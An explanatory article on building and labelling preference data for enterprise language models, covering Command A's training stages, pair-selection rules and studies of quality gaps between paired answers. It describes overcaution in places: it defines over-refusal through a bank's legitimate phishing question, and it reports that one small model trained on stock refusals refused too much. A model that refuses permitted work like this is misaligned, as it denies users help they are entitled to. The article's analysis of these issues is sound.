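# Training Enterprise Language Models on Human and Model-Labelled Preferences

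## What preference data is and why enterprise models use it

Preference data consists of judgments about which of two answers to the same request is better. Companies that build language models collect many of these judgments and use them to adjust a model that has already learned to write. Some judgments come from people, and a growing share comes from other language models. Enterprise models, which companies sell to organisations for use in their own work, get much of their everyday behaviour from this training, including their tone, how closely they follow house rules and when they decline a request.

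### From raw text to preference training

Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs trillions of tokens (short chunks of text) through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The resulting base model encodes a good deal of information about language and the world, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with three more, because web pages often list questions together.

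Post-training covers everything after that. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example completions. A completion, or response, is the text the model produces in answer to a prompt. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers: standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and the user's request. In the standard arrangement, the training loss counts only the tokens of the completion, so the model learns to write answers and not prompts. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a model for business customers, describes this arrangement.

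*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses of SFT. Its objective treats all departures from the example alike, so it may penalize an invented fact no more than a harmless synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate every example in the set, including the poor ones.

Preference training uses a different kind of data, the preference pair, which consists of one prompt with a preferred completion and a dispreferred one. Suppose an employee asks the company assistant for a two-sentence summary of the parental-leave policy. The first completion gives the length of the leave and the deadline for applying. The second gives both facts and adds that only staff with a year of service qualify. Anyone with the policy open can pick the second within a minute, since a new employee who read the first might plan around leave they cannot take.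 Writing the ideal summary is much harder, because the policy may have a dozen conditions, too many for two sentences, and two careful writers would choose different ones to include.

Comparisons are easy to make, but each one carries far less information than a written answer. It does not identify what was wrong with the losing completion, and if both completions are bad, it still marks one as better.

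An annotator is a person who makes such a choice, or who rates or rewrites completions. A model judge is a language model prompted to do the same job, and a judge panel is a group of model judges whose verdicts the developer combines by vote or average. A label can be a choice of one completion over the other, or a soft label, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely or how strongly one completion is preferred.

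Developers use the labels in two main ways. They can train a reward model, which learns from the labels to give any completion a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring completions. Or they can skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). In both cases, the model being trained is called the policy. A frozen copy, called the reference model, keeps the policy from drifting too far.

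### History, 2017 to 2022

The method came to language models from work on simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, and nobody knows how to write a scoring rule. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They trained a reward function on the answers and used it to train the robot. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach the new behaviours. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the system learned just as much from them.

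OpenAI then applied the idea to text. Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. The advantage came partly from length, which explained about a third of the gap between preference-trained and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, which extended the method to requests of all kinds. Forty contractors supplied the human data. The team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 with ranked completions for a reward model, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.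 The contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

### What makes a model "enterprise"

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions in OpenAI's web interface. Makers of enterprise models often have no such supply. Cohere writes in its model training privacy notice of May 2026 that its models are not for direct use by consumers, and that customers mostly run them in their own or third parties' environments, where Cohere cannot see the inputs. This is practical because Command A runs on two data-centre graphics chips. Cohere may train on de-identified inputs where a user has given permission, but it cannot count on a broad supply of real requests.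 It has to invent or commission requests that resemble its customers' work and find someone to judge the answers in the customers' place.

An enterprise model also has to satisfy two customers, the organisation that deploys it and the end user who types the requests. The organisation puts its rules in a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to the whole conversation and that Cohere calls a preamble. Cohere's examples are to always respond in French, always use JSON (a structured data format that other software can read) and never use a certain word. The end user may never see these rules and may not like them. Someone who writes in English to a French insurer's assistant could reasonably consider a reply in French a bad answer, even though the insurer would consider it correct.

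An annotator who compares two completions without seeing the system prompt will sometimes mark the wrong one as better, which teaches the model to disregard its deployer's instructions. To address this in Command A, Cohere generated a wide variety of preambles (system prompts), attached them to prompts, and took them into account both when producing completions and when collecting preferences. Annotators then have to judge on behalf of both the deployer and the end user, although they are usually neither.

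Enterprise answers must also rest on supplied documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model writes search queries, receives passages from a company's files or another source, and composes its answer from them. Cohere trains its models to cite the passages they use. An answer that is true in general but absent from the files can be a failure, and so can a fluent summary that drops one clause of a contract. The output often has to fit a format too, because software will process it. A program can check whether JSON is valid much more easily than whether a summary is faithful to the contract or a refusal was sensible. If a bank's fraud team asks how a phishing email works, for example, the model should answer, and declining such a legitimate request is called over-refusal. Preference data is useful to enterprise developers mainly for qualities such as faithfulness and sensible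 refusal, which someone has to judge by reading the answer.

### The stages of Command A

Cohere built Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model that works in 23 languages, from a base model in six steps. It first trained an Instruct model to follow instructions. Cohere's overview describes this step as supervised learning, but its more detailed account adds preference training and says the final Instruct model came from a preference-trained checkpoint. In the second step, Cohere trained six copies of the Instruct model, called SFT experts, one each for code, safety, RAG, mathematics, multilingual work and general long-context use. In the third, it combined their parameters into a single model, the SFT Soup. In the fourth, it trained six RL experts for the same domains, using pairwise comparisons or automatically checkable rewards, depending on the domain. In the fifth, it merged these experts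 into the RL Soup. The last step, polishing, was meant to improve the model's writing style and how people experience it in conversation. It began with supervised training on the best of several sampled completions, then alternated between training on stored preference data and reinforcement learning on fresh completions until human ratings stopped improving.

### Preference training beside checkable answers

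The split between the RL experts follows a wider shift towards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a final number with the known solution. The developer can then reward the model for being right without needing an opinion about which answer is better. Cohere lists mathematics and code as domains for this method, and safety and multilingual work as domains for preference pairs. But the code expert also trained on preference pairs, which covered style conventions, documentation and formatting.

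In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell in November 2026, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) described how post-training recipes have changed. The recipes of 2022 and 2023 had InstructGPT's three stages. Those of 2024 added more stages and the first verifiable rewards. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length, and large-scale reinforcement learning became central. The recipes of 2026 train many specialist models and combine them into one. Lambert also showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power. By that estimate, the share used for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while the share used for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The estimate does not separate preference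 training from verifiable rewards, so how much each contributed to the growth is unclear.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two training recipes in detail. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 relied more on checkable problems. It trained on reasoning problems of this kind until performance levelled off, then added reward models for general preferences in the final stage, alongside verifiable rewards. The textbook also cites Command A as an example of training specialist models and merging their weights. In the method that became popular in 2026, the specialists instead act as teachers for a single student model.

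Preference training no longer drives the largest gains in reasoning, and in recipes like R1's it has become closer to a finishing step. Judgments about quality matter no less than before, however. Lambert notes that current reinforcement learning relies heavily on language models as graders wherever a program cannot check the answer, so model judgments now supply scores in a stage that was meant to avoid them. Enterprise customers care about tone, faithfulness to documents and sensible refusals, so a large part of an enterprise developer's work probably still involves answers that a program cannot check.

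### How little makers disclose

Command A's report is unusually open about all this. The documentation for its successor, Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026, covers post-training in one sentence. That sentence lists labelled datasets, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the aim of good performance across many domains, but does not use the word "preference". The model card for the older model, Cohere's *c4ai command a 03 2025*, did name preference training. Cohere may still use the method, since the Command A report classes preference training as reinforcement learning and the newer documentation may do the same.

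Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the aim is to make training data more transparent and to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026), dated 31 July, names one public text source, the web archive Common Crawl. It gives little detail about post-training data. Cohere says it "may work with vendors, annotators, and other third-party experts" to create or improve specialised datasets, and that it generated synthetic data with Command A and other models of its own. It also says it may use other AI models for purposes that include "data evaluation", which may or may not cover model judges. The summary does not mention preference labels,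 give a number of comparisons, or identify who made them.

The template is partly at fault. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes how it sorts data by origin into public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. Preference labels are judgments attached to text, so they don't fit naturally into this scheme. The paper uses 242 metrics based on the template's fields to grade summaries for transparency and usefulness. A provider could probably earn a high grade without explaining how anyone chose between two completions.

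Most providers do poorly even by that measure. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed their first five documents in January 2026. The Swiss public model Apertus scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with a D and an F. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) put the typical grade at C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, complained that companies wrote "may", which leaves readers unsure whether they did what they described.

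By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries. Command A+ had a C on both counts, slightly better than most of Anthropic's Claude models, which had a C and a D+. The lab also listed 46 models for which it could find no summary, though it concluded in a preliminary analysis that they need one. Many of these come from companies that supply businesses: several of IBM's Granite models, two Palmyra models from Writer, a ServiceNow model, and three smaller models from Cohere, which makes Command A+.

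## How prompts and pairs of completions are built

Suppose a company deploys an assistant that answers employees' HR questions. Its system prompt requires it to answer only from the supplied policies, use no more than two sentences and cite the section it relied on. The prompt also includes the company's annual leave policy. Section 4.2 lets employees carry over up to five unused days, which expire on 31 March. An employee asks whether unused holiday carries over into next year.

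Completion A reads: "Yes, you can carry over up to five days, but you must use them by 31 March (Annual Leave Policy, section 4.2)."

Completion B is warmer and two and a half times as long: "Good news! The company knows that a busy year can make it hard to take all of your holiday, so you can carry over up to five unused days. Just remember to use them by 31 March, because they expire after that. You will also need your manager's written approval before the end of December."

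B's last sentence states a rule that many employers have but this policy doesn't contain. An employee who reads B in January may conclude that it is too late to ask and give up five days of leave. B also breaks the length limit and cites nothing. A is clearly the better completion, though someone who hadn't checked the policy could easily prefer B.

### The fields of a preference pair

Google lets customers tune its Gemini models on their own preference pairs. The file format, as Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* describes it, has room for very little besides the text:

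| Field | What it holds | In the HR example |
|---|---|---|
| `system_instruction` (optional) | Standing instructions | The rules on sources, length and citation |
| `contents` | The conversation so far, ending with a user turn | The leave policy and the employee's question |
| `completions`, score 1 | The preferred completion | Completion A |
| `completions`, score 0 | The dispreferred completion | Completion B |

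The format has no separate field for documents, so the leave policy has to go into one of the two input fields. It accepts only text, and the input and completion together can total up to 128,000 tokens. The model is trained only on the completions.

The score can only be 1 or 0, and there is nowhere to give a reason. In Google's sample pair, a user asks for the name of their favourite fruit, and "Apple! Apple! Apple!" is preferred to a plain sentence with the same answer. In the HR pair, nothing in the file would show that B lost because of an invented rule and not because it was long or friendly. The model can only learn this from the contrast between the completions, so the developer's choice of completions matters a good deal.

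### Collecting prompts

The easiest prompts to obtain are those a developer already has. For *LLM-jp-4*, a family of openly documented Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) drew most of their preference prompts at random from their supervised fine-tuning data. The only new source they added was a set of safety-related instructions. The models are general-purpose, but their report gives more detail on how pairs were selected than Command A's does.

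For Command A, Cohere relied mainly on synthetic prompts tailored to individual domains, most of them enterprise domains. Its annotators worked through several turns of each conversation, so later prompts include the earlier exchange. For tasks that involve tools, the prompt also lists the available tools and any instructions the user has added.

If the safety prompts were all dangerous requests, the right answer would always be to refuse, so Cohere balanced them with two kinds of prompt that the model should answer. Some ask for information on a sensitive topic, and others are harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones in vocabulary and structure. An HR assistant would need both kinds. A question about how to report harassment shares most of its words with material that a crude filter would block.

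One model can write the prompts and another can answer them. Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, used a small model, Gemma-2-9b-it, to write and filter 10,000 open-ended prompts, and the much stronger GPT-4o to answer them. This makes sense if a plausible question is easier to write than a good answer.

Cohere varied its generated system prompts so that the model could handle unfamiliar instructions. Variety probably also keeps the model from applying one instruction everywhere. If every training prompt set a two-sentence limit, the model could become brief even when the deployer had not asked for it. The developer also has to attach the system prompt before generating the completions. If someone added "Always respond in French" to the finished HR example, neither completion would follow it, but the label would still mark A as the one to imitate.

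### Where the completions come from

The simplest way to get two different completions is to run the model twice. A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the token's probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. When $T$ is near zero, the top-scoring token is almost always chosen, so two runs produce nearly identical completions. At higher temperatures, unlikely tokens appear more often, so completions vary more but also contain more mistakes. For Command A, Cohere sampled two completions per prompt at different temperatures. Liu and colleagues sampled four at a temperature of 1.0, excluding the least likely tokens.

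Developers call completions "on-policy" when they come from the model being trained. Their main advantage is that they contain the mistakes that model makes. Liu and colleagues built a separate set of DPO pairs for each of their two models. An enterprise developer who wants to stop its HR assistant from inventing rules would do well to start with rules the assistant has actually invented.

Completions can also come from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Cohere experimented with a cycle in which it collected completions from several checkpoints under varying conditions, added human-written ones, and scored them all with a reward model. It used the scores to make pairs and fine-tuning examples, retrained the model, and repeated the cycle with the newest checkpoints. Cohere kept the human-written completions for prompts where no checkpoint produced a good answer.

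In Cohere's basic recipe, annotators rate both completions and rewrite the winner if it falls short of the top rating. Cohere then pairs completions that have different ratings, including the rewrites. One prompt therefore yields up to three pairs: the rewrite over the original winner, the rewrite over the loser, and the original winner over the loser.

The reverse method is to damage a good completion. For example, a developer can insert "with your manager's written approval" after "five days" in completion A. The result is 27 words long, cites the right section and differs from A only in the invented rule. Nobody has to judge which version is better, because the developer put the error there. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, suggested such targeted corruptions as an easy source of pairs but left them for future work. The weak point is probably that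 the inserted errors may not be ones the assistant makes. If it never invents approval rules, a thousand pairs that penalise them won't teach it much.

Refusals are hard to collect from a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse, because it may answer a dangerous request every time. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of getting them for a small chat model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. It isn't an enterprise model, and the report, though dated July 2026, compares it with models from 2023 and 2024. Both methods used the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer as the dispreferred completion. For the preferred completion, the first method used a refusal from a human-written collection, and the second used the model's own refusal, which the researchers elicited with a system prompt.

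Li and colleagues used refusals written by the model itself instead of by humans. For a test request asking how to create a harmful computer virus, the human-written refusal was a stock apology that would fit any question, while the model's own refusal named the subject and declined to give steps or guidance. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, which means that the model assigned their wording a low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too much and lose other abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The report gives no refusal rates for either kind of training data, so the size of the effect is unclear. The choice does fit Cohere's rule that preferred refusals must not apologise. Apologies are common in safety datasets, and a model can learn to apologise more easily than it can learn which requests to refuse.

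Licences also limit the choice of source. Liu and colleagues built their data using only models with open-source licences, and ruled out OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. They note that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models. A company that sells its own language models probably couldn't use Yin and Shi's method, which depends on GPT-4o for every answer.

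### Choosing two completions

Four candidate completions make six possible pairs, and the developer has to decide which to keep. For Command A's final polishing stage, Cohere took the completion with the highest reward-model score as preferred and the one with the lowest as dispreferred. It also dropped prompts whose completions had a low average score, because even the best of those completions would be a poor example to train on.

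Where Cohere could check completions more directly, it sorted them into passes and failures. It preferred a completion that followed all the instructions to one that did not, a correct mathematical answer to a wrong one, and code that passed all its unit tests to code that failed them. Cohere found that its reasoning model could tolerate some incorrect solutions in supervised fine-tuning, but that correctness was critical in preference training, where a mistake can reverse which completion is preferred.

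Cohere then removed any of these pass-or-fail pairs in which the reward model scored the failing completion above the passing one. This filter catches some bad labels, such as a wrong program that passed weak tests, but it can also remove correctly labelled pairs. Suppose the reward model overrates warm, fluent prose and scores B above A, while a check of the instructions passes A and fails B. The filter would remove this pair and others like it, in which the failing completion scores higher because it is well written, despite breaking a rule.

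Liu and colleagues published their thresholds for LLM-jp-4. A model judge scored the four completions for each prompt, and the best and worst became the pair if they met these conditions:

| Rule | Helpfulness pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| Highest score | Above 6 | Above 3 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| Longer completion | At most 1.5 times the shorter | At most 1.5 times the shorter |

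When several completions tied for last place, the researchers kept up to two of them as dispreferred, each in its own pair. They ended up with 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Fewer than 1% of the smaller model's pairs came from the safety source.

The gap rule seems to have left fewer pairs where the model did well. The smaller model's set has 5,000 pairs from one mathematics source at the low reasoning setting but only 874 at the high setting. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a likely reason is that longer reasoning produced four good answers more often, and answers with equal scores can't form a pair.

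If the judge gave A a 9 and B a 6, the HR pair would meet both score thresholds but fail the length rule, because B is 2.5 times as long as A. The length rule is meant to stop the model from learning that length itself is good or bad, and in this pair the better answer is also the shorter one. A pair made of A and the version of A with the inserted approval rule would pass, because that version is only about 1.2 times as long.

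The minimum score gap between two completions can also depend on their quality. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that read text from images, requires a wider gap for mediocre pairs. If neither completion scores above 900 points but at least one exceeds 800, their scores must differ by at least 400. The paper argues that two similar, middling completions produce nearly the same training updates, which impairs learning. A wide gap gives the model a clear pattern to avoid even if the better completion is flawed. The developers also deliberately kept degenerate text, such as endless repetition, among the dispreferred completions.

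### How far apart the completions should be

The difference in quality between two completions is easy to confuse with the number of ways they differ. The HR answer with the inserted rule differs from A by five words, yet one is right and the other could make an employee lose a week's holiday. Two polite, accurate answers may share hardly a phrase and be equally good.

The argument for keeping differences between the two completions few is that preference training raises the probability of the preferred completion relative to the other, so the model can learn from every difference between them, whether or not it had anything to do with the label. From the original HR pair, a model could learn to stick to the policy, but it could equally learn to be curt or to avoid "Good news!".

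In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a method called CLAIR to address this concern. They sampled an answer from the model they wanted to train, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had the stronger GPT-4 Turbo improve it with as few changes as possible. The revision became the preferred completion and the original the dispreferred one. In one example, the model miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision kept the outline of the answer but changed the count from two to three.

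They compared CLAIR with three other ways of building pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. The gains below are in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 training checkpoints. Overlap is the share of distinct tokens that the two completions have in common.

| Preferred completion | Dispreferred completion | Overlap | Gain with DPO | Gain with best preference method |
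|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision (CLAIR) | The model's own answer | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Better of the model's two answers | The other answer | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Better of two other models' answers | The other answer | 18% | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer | The model's own answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.20 |

The first and last rows make the best comparison. In both, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred completion and the model in training wrote the other, but training on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions improved the model, while training on its fresh answers made the model worse. Using a stronger model didn't help when its answers differed from the trained model's in many irrelevant ways.

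In its headline result, CLAIR closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, but only with a new training method that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred completion. With ordinary DPO, CLAIR did much worse than judging two of the model's own answers. On a later set of test questions, the two scored about the same under DPO, at 5.05 and 5.20 points. The revisions also weren't always minimal. In the restaurant example, GPT-4 Turbo added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The result supports careful contrasts, but a developer who uses DPO can't count on much benefit from them.

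The same principle applies to agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that fills in web forms while a checker passes or fails each step. Suppose one attempt sets a ticket's priority to "High", as the goal requires, and another sets it to "Low". Pairing the two whole attempts would mark every step of the failed one as worse, including the correct steps. The paper recommends finding two attempts that reached the same page and then diverged, and pairing only the actions they took there. Because the page and the goal are the same for both actions, the pair isolates one decision.

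#### The quality gap

Researchers disagree more about how large the gap in quality between the two completions should be. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, concluded that the quality of the preferred completion matters most. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt, then varied either the preferred or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model and the score is corrected for length. The starting model won 12.7% of comparisons.

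One experiment used prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. With the dispreferred answer held at the worst quality level, improving the preferred answer from low to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred answer was held at the best level and the dispreferred one varied, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. In a further test, widening the quality gap between the two answers without changing the preferred ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the preferred answers with the gap held roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

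With prompts from a second dataset, Open Assistant 2, the best pairs raised the chat win rate to about 20% but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of whether models follow explicit instructions, from 74.3 to about 72. Pairs with poor preferred answers lowered the IFEval score to 66.5. That score would matter more than the win rate to a developer whose customers rely on system prompts.

Geng and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the preferred completion only has to be roughly as good as the model in training, and that beyond this point the size of the quality gap between the two completions matters most. In one experiment, they used an artificial measure of quality, the number of bold section headers in an answer. Their model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 headers on average. Fine-tuning on answers with three headers reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that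 preferred three headers to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a header. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while using pairs with three headers in both answers barely changed it from 5.9.

The model had learned which way to change its answers and went far past every example in that direction. The same effect appeared on real tasks, though it was much smaller. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, although the training data contained no answers better than its own. Fine-tuning on its own answers alone lowered the average to 62.7.

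Geng and colleagues then scaled the idea up to replace the preference data of Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. The original used large models to write the answers and GPT-4o to score them, which cost about $10,000. They instead paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred, without using a judge. Their model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks, and generating the data took about 6% as much computation.

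A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to show where the two groups part ways. Assuming that preferred and dispreferred completions are independent draws, they worked out the model that would minimise the DPO objective:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model assigns to completion $y$ for prompt $x$. $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the completion's probabilities among the preferred and the dispreferred data, and $\beta$ sets how closely training keeps the policy to the reference model. Developers often choose a $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10, so a completion that is twice as common among the preferred data as among the dispreferred data gets about 1,000 times its original weight before the probabilities are rescaled.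 At 0.5, the value for LLM-jp-4, it gets four times its original weight. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the formula shows how a small difference between the preferred and dispreferred data can greatly change how often the model produces a completion.

Pan and colleagues infer from such results that the preferred completions limit what DPO can achieve, but these completions don't set a hard limit. The inference rests on the fact that the objective has no direct way to promote an answer that never appears in the data. It would hold if the model learned about each completion separately, but a neural network generalises from one to another, and the 81 headers appeared in no training example.

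The practical disagreement is harder to settle. Both groups started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, an early stage of Tülu 3, but Pan and colleagues relied mostly on a chat score, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 varied benchmarks. Perhaps a model learns an attractive chat style by copying good answers, while a consistent gap between the paired answers is enough to sharpen skills it already has, but neither paper tests this directly.

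#### Donkey and the cost to other abilities

Yin and Shi studied how a wide score gap between paired answers affects abilities the pairs were not meant to change. For their dataset, Donkey, they sampled two GPT-4o answers to each of 10,000 prompts at a temperature of 0.7. They removed identical answers and checked a sample by hand for factual errors. The answers averaged 9.33 on a ten-point scale, with a gap of 1.20. Comparable open-ended pairs from UltraFeedback averaged 8.64, with a gap of 5.51.

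Each dataset was used to train the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B-it by a method related to DPO. The first Donkey row uses labels from a single reward model. Arena-Hard is a chat test built from difficult user requests, and Math500 is a set of math problems.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.7 | 47.5 | 19.6 |
| UltraFeedback, 60,000 pairs | 40.1 | 41.9 | 6.6 |
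| Donkey, 10,000 pairs | 48.2 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| Donkey with random labels | 43.0 | 49.7 | 18.0 |

Training on UltraFeedback reduced the model's mathematics score by two-thirds, while training on Donkey did not reduce it. But the two datasets have different prompts and authors, so the gap between paired answers may not be the cause. In a closer test, Yin and Shi kept Donkey's prompts and GPT-4o answers but paired them with much weaker answers from a 1-billion-parameter model, which widened the gap to 5.48. Compared with Donkey's best version, the AlpacaEval score was almost unchanged (52.4 against 52.2), but the mathematics score fell from 21.4 to 16.8. The wider gap did not harm chat performance, but it seems to have lowered the mathematics score.

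In the last row of the table, labels assigned at random still raised both chat scores a little. GPT-4o's answers were far better than anything the small model could write, so the small model gained from either answer in a pair. This fits Pan and colleagues' emphasis on good completions, and it means part of Donkey's improvement did not come from preferences.

Close pairs are also hard to label. Reward models usually agree on 80% to 90% of pairs in older datasets, but on Donkey the other judges agreed with the leading reward model only 53% to 63% of the time. Yin and Shi got good results by keeping only the 6,000 or so pairs on which two reward models agreed. Training on these pairs gave an average chat score of 55.9, compared with about 52 for sets of the same size labelled by one reward model. Requiring four judges to agree left 3,000 pairs, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 52.2 to 46.7.

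All of these models were small. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 72.0 to 75.0 in mathematics, so the benefit isn't confined to the weakest models. Nobody knows whether it holds for a model as large as Command A.

Both completions in a Donkey pair are also meant to be free of factual errors, so an HR pair built this way would consist of two faithful, cited answers, one a little clearer than the other. Such pairs could improve the assistant's tone without hurting its other skills, but they could not teach it to leave out rules that the policy doesn't contain, which matters most in the HR example. For that, the developer needs pairs in which one completion includes such a rule and preferably has no other errors.

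## How people label completions

In the HR example, the annotator sees the system prompt, the leave policy, the employee's question and two completions. Completion A is correct, while B is friendlier but invents an approval rule. Whether the annotator picks A depends partly on the developer's guidance on warmth, length and accuracy, and partly on whether the annotator reads the policy.

### Guidelines

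The most complete public instructions for labelling come from the chipmaker Nvidia. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 labelled pairs with the guidelines for labelling them. The prompts came from public collections of real chatbot conversations, and 17 models wrote the completions.

Annotators first flag items that nobody should rate, including prompts with personal data and requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The rule is sensible for an open dataset, but a developer that sells to banks or law firms will have to get labels for financial or legal requests elsewhere.

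For the remaining items, the annotator scores each completion from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and can tick boxes for particular faults, such as an unwarranted refusal. The annotator then compares the two completions and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. Overall helpfulness counts most, followed by correctness (above all, following the instructions and getting the facts right) and then clarity. Length and complexity should matter only when everything else is equal.

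Under these rules, A is "much better" than B, because B contains a major mistake and doesn't follow all the instructions. The guidelines reserve that label for cases such as when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or when one follows all the instructions and the other doesn't.

Guidelines also determine what the labels are useful for. Wang and colleagues asked their code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the code items then picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs on JudgeBench, which ignores style. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers suspect that the attention to style caused the low score. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation, because the annotators had work experience in software engineering.

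### Ratings, comparisons and ties

Cohere had annotators rate each of Command A's completions separately, so the labels show whether both answers in a pair are good or both are bad, which a comparison alone can't do. But such ratings are coarse, so an annotator may give two answers a 4 and still slightly prefer one.

Cohere did not make preference pairs from such ties or ask for rewrites. If the assistant had invented a rule in both HR completions and the annotator had given each a 2, the item would have produced neither a pair nor a rewrite, even though the model clearly needed correcting.

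In the example, the annotator might give A a 4 and B a 2. Because A missed the top rating, the annotator would then rewrite it in words closer to the policy's: "Yes, you can carry over up to five unused days, which expire on 31 March (Annual Leave Policy, section 4.2)." The rewrite also serves as a fine-tuning example. The conversation then continues. If the employee next asks whether a manager has to approve the carry-over, the right answer is that the supplied policy doesn't mention approval.

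Cohere used the same preference samples to train both Command A and its reward model. A wrong label can therefore affect Command A directly, and again later when Cohere uses the reward model to choose completions for training.

Cohere collects both scores and preferences when it evaluates finished models. Annotators score each completion from 1 to 5, can label common faults, and then choose among five options: A much better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better or B much better. Software shuffles the order of the completions because some people favour whichever comes first. About 65 annotators contribute to a typical run of 800 prompts. Separating "much" from "slightly" did not change how the models ranked, but Cohere found that it helped annotators feel confident in their answers.

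Wang and colleagues did not let annotators mark ties. Their scale runs from −3 (the first completion is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and skips zero. Annotators who think two completions are equal have to mark the shorter one as slightly better. This keeps them from using a tie to avoid a hard decision, but it also adds a small preference for brevity unrelated to quality. Cohere used some ties to train its reward model, giving them a soft label of 0.5.

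The meaning of a scale also depends on who uses it. In Nvidia's data, annotators from the vendor Scale AI mostly rated one completion "better" than the other, while final scores from a second vendor, Translated, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, but Translated's prompts may also have been easier, so that the completions differed less. A developer who pools labels from two vendors could easily mistake differences in annotators' habits for differences in quality.

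### Review and majority votes

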